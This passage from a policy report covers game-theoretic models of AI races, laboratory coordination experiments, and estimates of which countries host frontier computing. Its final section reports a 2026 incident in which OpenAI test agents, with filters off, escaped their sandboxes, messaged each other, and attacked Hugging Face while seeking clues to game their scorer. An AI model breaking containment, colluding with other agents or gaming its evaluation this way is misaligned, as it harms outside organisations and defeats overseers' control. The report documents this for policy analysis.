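- Between 5 and 20 percent, both are equilibria.
- Above 20 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

A hazard of 4 percent a year means about a one-in-three chance of a disaster within ten years. These two firms, which count only their own lost profits, would still race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to society would find it easier to hold back.

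In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival keeps racing ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it races. The same leader would pace if its rival would also slow down after catching up.

Faster safety progress and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain. But if capabilities start far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that the leader prefers to keep going, even where pacing would be an equilibrium from a safer starting point.

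### Hidden models

Firms can see what a rival has released but often not what it uses internally. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to earn profits only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a firm that has promised to pace its development can race in secret. By the time its rival notices and starts racing too, the cheater has a permanent lead.

In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. Suppose the invented rates above still hold and firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's equation, pacing can then survive a lag of up to about three years and four months if the hazard above the threshold is a constant 10 percent a year, but only about eight months if it is 6 percent. Pacing can last whatever the lag once the hazard is above the upper cutoff, while no amount of openness makes it last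 below the lower one.

They conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work within the company. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they assumed that a firm that stops cannot start again. In that model, when disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Imperfect monitoring then turns the race into a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out for the other to stop.

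The lag model assumes that an internal model creates no risk until the firm deploys it externally. This assumption matters a great deal for import rules. If models can harm outsiders during testing or internal deployment, a firm that raced in secret would endanger its rival and everyone else before anyone could react.

### What rivals know about each other

Openness looks less attractive in a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Two states have fixed research capabilities, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety lowers a state's performance in the race by one unit. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − η if its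 rival wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is the "enmity" between the states. When η = 1, losing is as bad for a state as a disaster.

States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, which gives the weaker one little reason to gamble, or that they are close, which leads both to cut safety to get ahead. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that do not know their own capability are always at least as safe as states that know only their own.

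Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of not knowing a rival's strength. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal to discourage the United States, which could not check the claim and built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

These results conflict less with Fudenberg and Koh's than they seem to. The two states choose once, so information can change only how hard they try. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, so the ability to see a rival's progress makes a threat to resume racing credible. Disclosure seems likely to help if rivals have agreed to restraint or expect it, but could make things worse if two rivals merely learn that they are level.

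In the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters. In another version, both states test the technology, so the loser's safety matters too. If the two count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each invests 45 percent less in safety than in the basic version, unless both were already at full safety. This is the free-rider problem again, because part of the benefit of each state's care now goes to its rival. The second version is more realistic for AI, because a developer can cause harm in testing and then lose the race.

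### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states that learn as they compete. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and may move up a level in any period. It can wait, or use any version of the technology up to its level. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster, unless the state has reached level 3, where it has mastered the technology and can use it safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by e, the enmity, which is less than 1.

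Suppose one state is at level 1 and the other at level 2. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's crude version of the technology is unlikely to succeed, the laggard waits. Catching up then increases the danger, because both states may start to use an imperfect technology. If enmity is high and the crude version has a reasonable chance of success, the laggard uses it immediately despite the risk. Catching up would then reduce the danger, because at level 2 the laggard could use an equally powerful version that it understands better.

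Stafford and colleagues express this through the product of e and the chance that a level-1 version ends the race, by victory or disaster. Under some restrictions on the other parameters, nobody uses the technology before level 3 if that product is at most twice the risk of using a version one level below what a state could build. When the product is larger, a tie is the more dangerous position in the race, and above a higher cutoff a frustrated laggard is more dangerous than a tie. By contrast, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model with public information, a close race is the dangerous one.

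They also find that safety research can backfire. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if the risk per attempt is below about 17 percent, and neither does if it is above about 20 percent. An advance that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would start using their most powerful versions. Further advances would then reduce the danger.

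### Rules for sellers alone

A government that cannot regulate a foreign developer may instead regulate the companies that adapt the developer's model and sell it locally. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how this can reduce safety in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a general-purpose developer sets the technology's initial level of safety, and a specialist can raise it before selling the product. The two share the revenue, which increases with the product's safety. Each pays for its own improvements, and the cost rises steeply with the size of the improvement.

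In their worked example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the companies share revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. If a regulator bars the specialist from selling anything below 0.49 but requires nothing of the developer, the developer can cut its contribution to zero, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference or leave the market. The specialist does so, giving up nearly all its profit, and the product ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5.

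The rule that backfires is a weak one on the downstream company alone. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such rule exists in every version of this simple model in which both companies get part of the revenue. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. Rules on both companies can leave everybody better off. With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both companies earn more because each can rely on the other to meet its floor.

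The result applies to import rules only indirectly, because the model includes neither borders nor a shared disaster. Buyers lose little when a product scores 0.49 instead of 0.5, but other countries should worry that the developer's own effort fell from 0.25 to zero. If part of that effort was care in training or testing, which protects people who never buy the product, the specialist cannot replace it afterwards.

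### Which results depend on the set-up

The models differ in who the players are and in whose conduct creates the danger.

| Model | Players | Whose conduct sets the risk | When they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polborn | Two or more firms or states | The most reckless player | Once |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | The more capable firm | Continuously |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Two states | The winner, or both in an extension | Once |
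| Stafford and colleagues | Two states | Any state that uses the technology | In every period |
| Laufer and colleagues | A developer and a specialist | No shared disaster | One after the other |

In all the models of races, rivalry can make players take risks that they would avoid if each could count on the others' restraint. Stafford and colleagues obtain similar results even when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, because the fear of losing is enough to make both states cut corners. Another fairly general result is that risk rises as winning becomes more valuable or losing more harmful, and usually as a small lead matters more.

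Polborn's conclusion that all players end up equally reckless is less robust, because it depends on the assumptions that loosening safety is free and that players below the top level add no risk. He acknowledges that if x were a costly investment, players who care much less about winning might choose a lower x than the rest. With separate thresholds, a less eager player would also stop earlier, because its own loosening would add to the danger. The most eager player would still account for much of the risk. The effects of the number of players, a close race and openness are even less settled, since each can raise or lower risk depending on the model's assumptions.

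Applying a model of firms to states, or the reverse, can overstate or understate how much risk they would accept. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But a firm in their model loses only its profits in a disaster, whereas a government would presumably also count the deaths of its citizens, and so should accept less risk. A government may also fear a rival's victory far more than a firm fears losing market share, which could lead it to accept more.

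None of the models includes a state that buys AI products but develops none, although most states are in roughly that position. Polborn's model gives some idea of what such a state could achieve by refusing imports, which lowers the developer's prize, π. With two developers, cutting the more eager one's prize from 0.1 to 0.05 would halve the left side of Polborn's condition, from 0.024α to 0.012α, and allow a safer equilibrium, provided the other's prize is no higher than 0.05. If both prizes started at 0.1 and the refusal lowered only one, the risk would stay the same because the other would still be 0.1.

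## Laboratory experiments: how groups behave when the lowest effort counts

Economic theory does not determine which of the many equilibria under the minimum rule people will reach. Hirshleifer expected the best one, and Polborn assumed the safest one when estimating risk. Since the 1980s, economists have tested such expectations by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play games in which the lowest contribution counts for everyone.

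### Taking turns

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, asked why people free-ride less than traditional theory predicts. They suspected it was partly because not every public good depends on the sum of contributions. Their players contributed to public goods that depended on the sum, the minimum or the maximum of contributions, sometimes one after another and sometimes simultaneously, as in a sealed-bid auction.

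Under the minimum rule, players can coordinate on high effort much more easily if they move in turn. Suppose again that each unit of safety is worth 2 to each player, that each unit of effort costs 1, and that nobody can contribute more than 10. If A contributes 10 first, B gains by matching it, so A can contribute 10 without worrying that B will contribute less. Under the maximum rule, A does best to contribute nothing, because B will then prefer contributing 10 to having no safety.

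When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory for all three rules, with the least free-riding under the minimum rule and the most under the maximum rule. When players chose simultaneously, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

### Large groups and pairs

Harrison and Hirshleifer's players worked in pairs. Much larger groups did far worse when van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had them choose simultaneously and without talking. Each player picked a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, and earned in dollars

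0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

If everyone chose 7, each player earned $1.30. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10, whereas a player who chose 1 earned $0.70 whatever the others did.

As with the countries that had to choose between 10 and 0, a player who expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1 needs better than even odds that all of them will choose 7 to justify choosing it too. In a group of 16, the player must be more than 95 percent sure that each of the 15 others will choose 7.

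Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds. After each round, players could work out the lowest number from their own earnings, but not who had chosen it. Choices quickly fell to 1 and stayed there. In four of the six sessions, van Huyck and colleagues then stopped charging players for choosing more than the minimum, and the groups soon rose to 7. When the charge came back for another five rounds, they fell to 1 again.

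Pairs reached 7 if the same two people stayed together, but not if they changed partners every round. So it mattered that partners would meet again, not only that the group was small. Clark and Sefton later found this effect in a simpler two-person game with one safe option and one that paid more only if both chose it. In the first round, 60 percent of people who would keep the same partner chose the risky option, compared with 30 percent of those who would not.

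Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributed the pattern to players' uncertainty about what the others would do, which the usual ways of choosing among equilibria did not capture. On this reading, people's doubts about one another were enough to produce the pattern in large groups, even if nobody was selfish or confused. A low result in one round then gave players good reason to doubt one another in the next.

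Other economists repeated the experiment with the same payments and groups of 6 to 14 people, and effort collapsed in those too, so having few players does not guarantee high effort.

### Ways out of the collapse

In *When and Why?* (2006), Devetag and Ortmann surveyed the experiments that followed and concluded that coordination failure was probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it, because experimenters had found so many ways to avoid it. Camerer, a leading experimental economist, had concluded in 2003 that such failure was common.

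One way to raise a group's lowest effort is to change the payments. Brandts and Cooper raised the reward for reaching the highest common effort, and groups reached it more often. Goeree and Holt got a similar result by making effort cheaper. These results agree with the theory of technology transfer, in which a country that makes safety cheaper for a careless neighbour also helps itself.

Letting players talk first also helps, even when their promises aren't binding. Blume and Ortmann used van Huyck and colleagues' payments but let each player first announce the number he or she intended to choose. Groups quickly reached 7, and many players chose it from the start. Cooper and colleagues studied pairs in which each player earned 1,000 points if both took a risk, 800 for playing safe, and nothing for taking the risk alone. Without messages, pairs regularly failed to reach 1,000. They still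 often failed when only one player could send a message, but not when both could.

When Weber enlarged groups one person at a time and told newcomers how the group had played so far, high effort could survive the growth. Cachon and Camerer charged people a fee to play, which solved the coordination problem completely. They attributed this to loss avoidance. Someone who has paid $1.00 to play the seven-number game is certain to lose money by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and knows that the same is true for the others.

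Showing small groups everyone's choices, rather than just the lowest, usually helped, though it did not in van Huyck and colleagues' own test. Dealing with each other repeatedly over varied problems also seems to help. Rankin and colleagues put people in groups of eight for 75 two-person games whose payments kept changing. Even in games where the safe option was relatively attractive, the share of cooperative choices rose from 65 percent in the first ten rounds to about 90 percent in the last ten.

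Devetag and Ortmann make a weaker claim about the world outside the laboratory than about the laboratory. They acknowledge that few experimenters changed one thing at a time, and that hardly anyone tried to match the payments or other conditions to those of a real problem.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

Players in the seven-number game know exactly what each level of effort is worth, but nobody knows how much care would prevent an AI disaster. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested the effect of this kind of uncertainty on 580 students in Vienna, in groups of ten.

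Each student had 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pool. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the other ten 50 cents each. Every token in the pool paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but each member lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. The minimum rule required every member to contribute at least the threshold, while the sum rule required the group's total to reach a threshold ten times as large.

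Some groups knew the threshold was 15 tokens per person (150 in total). Others knew only that it lay in a narrow range, from 14 to 16 per person (140 to 160 in total), or in a wide one, from 10 to 20 per person (100 to 200 in total). Everyone played once without communicating. Carlsson and colleagues then formed new groups, whose members proposed a group total and made a non-binding pledge before choosing again. Nobody learned any results until the end.

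Theory predicted that a wide range would do more harm under the sum rule. After the first ten tokens, each additional token costs a player 45 cents, because 5 cents come back from the pool. Under the sum rule, it raises the chance of success by only 1 in 101, which is worth about 15 cents, so players should hold back. Under the minimum rule, a token from a player who is below everyone else raises the chance by 1 in 11, which is worth €1.36, so players who trust one another should keep contributing.

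The students did the opposite. These are the average chances of reaching the threshold after pledges:

| What players knew about the threshold | Minimum rule | Sum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range | 15% | 50% |

Both declines under the minimum rule are statistically significant, while the differences under the sum rule are not. Each condition had only eight to ten groups, so the percentages are rough.

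The average contribution hardly changed, but a few people contributed much less. Under the minimum rule, 1 percent of players contributed fewer than 15 tokens when they knew the threshold. With the wide range, 17 percent did, and 5 percent contributed nothing. At that rate, about 40 percent of groups of ten would include at least one person who contributed nothing, compared with about 14 percent of groups of three. In the experiment, 40 percent of the groups of ten with the wide range had no chance of success.

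If all ten members had contributed all their tokens, the group would have been certain to succeed, and each member would have earned as much as a member of a group that exactly met the known threshold of 15.

Under the minimum rule, 30 percent of groups reached the known threshold without pledges, and 90 percent did with them. When the threshold could fall anywhere in the wide range, the chance of reaching it rose only from 2 percent without pledges to 15 percent with them. The round with pledges always came last, but players had learned nothing about one another between rounds, so experience probably explains little of the improvement.

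Pledges probably worked better with a known threshold because everyone could see which number to promise. With the wide range, players had to agree on a number and trust one another to keep to it, and 35 percent pledged all 20 tokens while others pledged less. A treaty that named a definite level of care might give states a number to agree on. Carlsson and colleagues did not test this, and naming a level would not ensure that it was high enough.

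Carlsson and colleagues' results under the sum rule conflict with earlier ones. They modelled their experiment on one that Barrett and Dannenberg ran in 2012, in which a wide range cut success from 80 percent to 7 percent. In a later experiment, even a narrow range cut it to zero, and players contributed only about half of what they had pledged. In Vienna, average contributions were close to average pledges. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that Barrett and Dannenberg's five practice rounds may have shown players how little pledges were worth, but say they can't be sure. If they are right, governments that have watched one another break promises should expect less from pledges than the Vienna results suggest.

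### Unequal and hidden costs

All the students in Vienna had the same costs and the same amount to lose, but governments differ in both. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) is a theoretical analysis of the minimum rule when each player knows only its own cost of effort. In this model, even a player with low costs holds back, because another player may have high costs and do less, which would make the extra effort useless.

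In one example, costs per unit vary between 0 and 1, and a player with no costs would want a safety level of 1. If the average cost is 0.2, the expected safety level is 0.6 for two players, 0.4 for three, 0.2 for four and zero for five. If the players knew one another's costs, five of them could still expect about 0.44. Hidden costs therefore lower the expected safety level more as the group grows.

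Barbieri and Malueg also found that if players can tell each other their exact costs, honesty is an equilibrium, and the group does as well as if it had known everything from the start. If players can say only whether their situation is favourable, honesty is not an equilibrium, presumably because a player with high costs would still like the others to make a large effort. A government that keeps the details of its AI programme secret for security reasons may be able to make only this vaguer kind of statement.

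### From students to states

If only a few states host developers that could cause a worldwide disaster, those states are more like van Huyck and colleagues' fixed pairs than a group of 16. They deal with each other constantly, can exchange promises, and can respond to what they see the others do. The experiments suggest starting with two or three of these states and admitting others gradually. They also suggest that each state should act openly so that the others can match it, as Harrison and Hirshleifer's players could when they took turns.

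The stakes in these experiments were tiny. The seven-number game paid at most $1.30 a round, and Carlsson and colleagues gave every student a €15 fee for turning up, which equaled the penalty for missing the threshold. Governments might be much more careful when they could lose millions of lives. They might also be less willing than students to rely on another player's promises.

The players also weren't competing for a prize. A player who chose 1 in the seven-number game saved some money but did not overtake anyone, whereas a careless AI developer may win the race. Cason and colleagues found that when two groups compete, letting members of each group talk to each other can leave people worse off because it helps them compete harder.

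Rivalry also makes promises less believable. Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate means little if the speaker gains from the other side's cooperation even when he breaks his own word, and experiments by Clark, Kay and Sefton support his argument. In the seven-number game, a player who plans to choose 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others do, so he has no reason to mislead them, but a developer that plans to race has a strong reason to persuade its rivals to slow down. The large benefits of nonbinding communication in the laboratory may therefore shrink in an AI race unless somebody can check the promises.

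Players in van Huyck and colleagues' experiments could work out the lowest number from their earnings after every round. Governments have no such signal, because a developer with a badly built sandbox may run tests for years without an accident, and from abroad it would look the same as a careful one.

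## Measurements: how few countries can host frontier training

In van Huyck's experiments, fixed pairs of players learned to keep their effort high, but large groups did not. Whether governments are more like the pairs or the large groups depends on how many of them host a developer that could cause a worldwide disaster. Such a developer needs several hundred thousand specialised chips, the electricity to run them, and staff who know how to train a large model. Chips are the easiest of these to count.

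### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 AI supercomputers found through company announcements, existing rankings and web searches. A system qualified if it had at least 1 percent of the computing power of the world's leading system when it began operating. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the list's total performance and China 15 percent. The American systems totaled 850,000 H100-equivalents, the Chinese ones 110,000 and those of the European Union 50,000. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

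The list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because companies have little reason to publish details of their systems. Pilz and colleagues still think the country shares are broadly representative. The Chinese share is the most doubtful, because Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the main public ranking of supercomputers in 2022, presumably to avoid American sanctions. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds.

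Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has since used two other methods. *Geopolitics of AI* follows chips through customs records, adds China's own production, and puts 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses financial reports and analysts' estimates to divide chip sales among the companies that bought them.

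| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers by location, March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Chips delivered since 2022, by destination | 72% | about 10% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |

The ownership figure for China leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power, and including it would raise China's share from 5 percent to about 8 percent. Smuggling can also distort customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

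These errors could change China's share by a factor of two or three, but they are unlikely to change the ranking of the countries, since the American share is at least five times the Chinese one by every method.

### The largest sites

A frontier developer usually wants many chips in one place so they can train one model together. Epoch AI estimates that the world's five largest AI data centres are all in the United States. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips and can draw 1,246 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of about 1 million H100s, and the next three, which serve Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, have about 800,000 each.

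Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large Chinese site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips. The site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, an eighteenth of Colossus 2's. According to Epoch AI, the largest site in the world had roughly that much in August 2024, and the record doubles every seven months. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same computing power. A country with plenty of electricity can therefore partly make up for weaker chips, though it also has to manufacture many more of them.

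Epoch AI finds data center sites through news reports, company announcements and social media, then studies satellite images and building permits. When it does not know which chips a site uses, it may estimate the site's power from the visible cooling equipment. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80 percent of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In early November 2026, the ranking still listed Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts.

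The method works better for companies that advertise their projects than for a government that wants to hide one. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power by September 2026. Outsiders cannot rule out a large secret cluster in the rest, but one as large as Colossus 2 would need more computing power than Chinese companies' entire recorded stock at the end of 2025.

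### Owners, users and hosts

A chip can be assigned to a country by its location, its owner or its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, an older site that SpaceXAI owns.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power AI developers used in December 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. All five are American companies or belong to one, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Epoch chose which developers to cover, so a Chinese developer with comparable use could be missing from the list. But by estimates of chip ownership, all Chinese companies together had only about 1 million H100-equivalents,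 fewer than OpenAI alone used.

The five developers used about 6 million chips, or roughly 30 percent of the world's total by Epoch's figures. Many of the other chips run services such as advertising and search, or serve cloud customers with smaller projects. A country's share of the world's chips is therefore a poor measure of how much frontier training it does. Poleg, a commentator, charts the training computation of notable models in Epoch's database by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

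In an Oxford study, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins took a census of the chips that customers can rent from public cloud companies. Their census, as summarised in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), sorts the world into a "Compute North", whose cloud centres are good enough to develop AI, a "Compute South", whose centres mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. This is useful to governments that want to regulate AI through the data centres on their territory. But the census omits clusters that companies build only for themselves, as Meta does, and it counts a foreign company's chips towards the country where they stand.

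When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, Malaysia can inspect the building, the United States can order the cloud company to cut the developer off, and China can regulate the developer. American export controls generally permit such rentals, as Epoch AI notes, and neither the smuggling estimates nor the ownership figures include them. If all three governments care about safety, they have three chances to stop a dangerous training run, but they may miss all three if each expects another to do the checking.

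### What lets more countries in

Training a model of a given ability takes less computation over time, because developers find better methods. *Compute & Hardware*, a compilation of figures, cites Epoch's estimate that efficiency doubles about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to fourteen months. At the central rate, the computation needed falls to an eighth in two years. The same drop takes 15 months at the fast end of the range and three and a half years at the slow end.

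Chinese models show how much less computation it now takes to train a capable model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little over a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, Kimi K2.5 scores 148 and the first GPT-4 scores 126. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, and Epoch estimates that its training took eleven times as much computation as Kimi's, though it calls this estimate speculative.

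A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed could perform Kimi K2.5's training computation in about 17 days. Many countries could buy or rent such a cluster. This estimate leaves out the engineers, as well as the experiments and failed attempts, which Epoch found took most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

Cheaper training does not by itself bring a country to the frontier, because the leaders use the same savings and also spend more. Pilz and colleagues put the growth of computation in the largest training runs at four- to fivefold a year. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, can save a follower a great deal of work, but only after someone has built the stronger model.

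Training across several sites may matter more at the frontier. Google reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several supercomputers, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. About thirteen sites like Horinger would match the Abilene data centre in raw computing power, although the links between them would slow training. Pilz and colleagues expect more developers to spread training across sites because a single site may not get enough electricity. A training run could then cross a border, and a ranking of single sites would be a worse guide to which countries can train which models.

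New clusters could also increase the number of host countries. Pilz and colleagues reported in 2025 that the governments of France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had begun investing in domestic AI infrastructure, but judged most of these projects small compared with the leading American systems. They noted that the United States could withhold chips from any project that threatened its lead. The five sites that Epoch expects to be the largest when completed, in 2027 and 2028, are all in the United States.

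Still, shares can change fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, each year's sales exceed those of all earlier years combined, so a country's position in 2028 depends mostly on chips not yet made. Much will depend on American export policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Without such sales, China has to rely largely on Huawei, which Epoch expects to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

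### How far behind open models are

A country that cannot train a strong model can download one if a developer publishes the weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far such models trail the best closed ones. For each day since January, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the older one. An earlier measurement, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave a lag of three months.

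Epoch thinks open models may lag closed ones by more than four months. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public tests, and closed developers do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber capabilities at six to seven months. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

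These lags are all measured from one release to another. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model with similar abilities would arrive seven to ten months after internal use began. Other governments would have that long to prepare for a dangerous ability if someone told them about it on the first day of internal use.

### Hosts, followers and users

For the purpose of preventing harm, countries fall into three groups. Hosts are countries where a developer can train a model about as capable as any in the world. The United States is a host, China is a borderline case, and no other country is close. In the same week of April 2026, Moonshot released a model that scores 152 on Epoch's index and OpenAI released one that scores 158. A gap that small could close if Chinese companies pooled their chips or found a better method, so it seems prudent to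 count China as a host.

If a harm requires abilities that no earlier model had and begins in training, testing or internal deployment, it depends mainly on the countries that host frontier training. Developers there are the first to find out what a model with new abilities does when it gets out of a sandbox.

Followers are countries that could train a model as good as the best of a year ago. China has already done this. Judging by the 17-day calculation, several European countries, Japan and the Gulf states might have enough hardware, or could rent it, but few companies there seem to be trying. Followers matter once the models they can train are dangerous. If last year's best models could already help someone make a biological weapon, for example, every follower would have to keep its developers from publishing such a model, and everyone's protection would depend on the least careful follower.

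Nearly every country is a user, meaning that someone there can run a released model. Running one copy of a large open-weight model takes one or two servers with eight AI chips each, and small models run on a laptop. Misuse of open weights can therefore start anywhere, including places without AI companies or AI laws. A government can forbid its citizens to use the model, but it cannot stop the file at the border or stop a criminal abroad from using the model against its hospitals. Here too, protection has to come from whoever decides whether to publish the model. Importing states can do more about harm to their own consumers from paid services, since the provider can cut off access in a country that refuses the product.

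### How few signatures are needed

For now, an agreement on how developers train and test frontier models would need both the United States and China. Suppose, again with invented probabilities, that five American and four Chinese developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and that joining the agreement cuts a developer's chance to 0.1 percent. The total risk is 8.6 percent if neither country joins, 5.3 percent if only China joins, 4.4 percent if only the United States joins, and 0.9 percent if both do. One country's refusal therefore leaves roughly half of the original risk in place, whereas under the strict minimum rule it would leave all of it.

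On an optimistic reading, two governments can negotiate more easily than 190, and fixed pairs did well in the laboratory. Each government can bind all the developers on its territory, so nobody has to persuade nine companies separately. The largest sites are also hard to hide, since Epoch can find gigawatt data centres with commercial satellite images and public records. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments could use intelligence on one another's computing capacity to help verify an agreement. The United States strongly influences which country becomes the third host, because American companies design most of the chips.

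Having only two hosts could also make an agreement harder to reach. Two was the most dangerous number of rivals in Polborn's model, at least when the gain from winning is no greater than the loss from a disaster. If either host refuses to sign, nobody can outvote or replace it, and the other 190 or so governments have little to offer it. China is behind, so it might see a promise of restraint as a promise to stay behind. Satellites also cannot show whether a developer is careful.

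The optimistic reading seems right that only a few countries need to sign, but too hopeful about how long that will remain true. Two signatures might be enough for several years to prevent harm that only a brand-new model could cause. For harm that released models can already cause, two would be enough only if both governments also stopped their developers from publishing the weights and no other follower published a model of its own. Based on the cyber figures, governments would have about half a year after the first release to arrange this.

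## Incidents in 2026: harm that began in development and testing

In 2026, several American developers discovered that models they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The damage was modest, but these cases are the most direct evidence so far of where harm from a frontier model can begin and whom it can reach. Most involved agents, models that work through a task on their own by running programs and browsing the web.

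### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible, and thought it might be a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight one. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents involved were its own.

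AI agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models. To measure the models' full abilities, it had switched off the filters that its customers' versions have. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Instead, agents found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then attacked Hugging Face because they expected to find material there that would help them pass the test.

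Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The investigators think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions.

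The agents obtained some internal data and private code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models and datasets that its users download. If they had, the harm could have spread to every country where people use those files.

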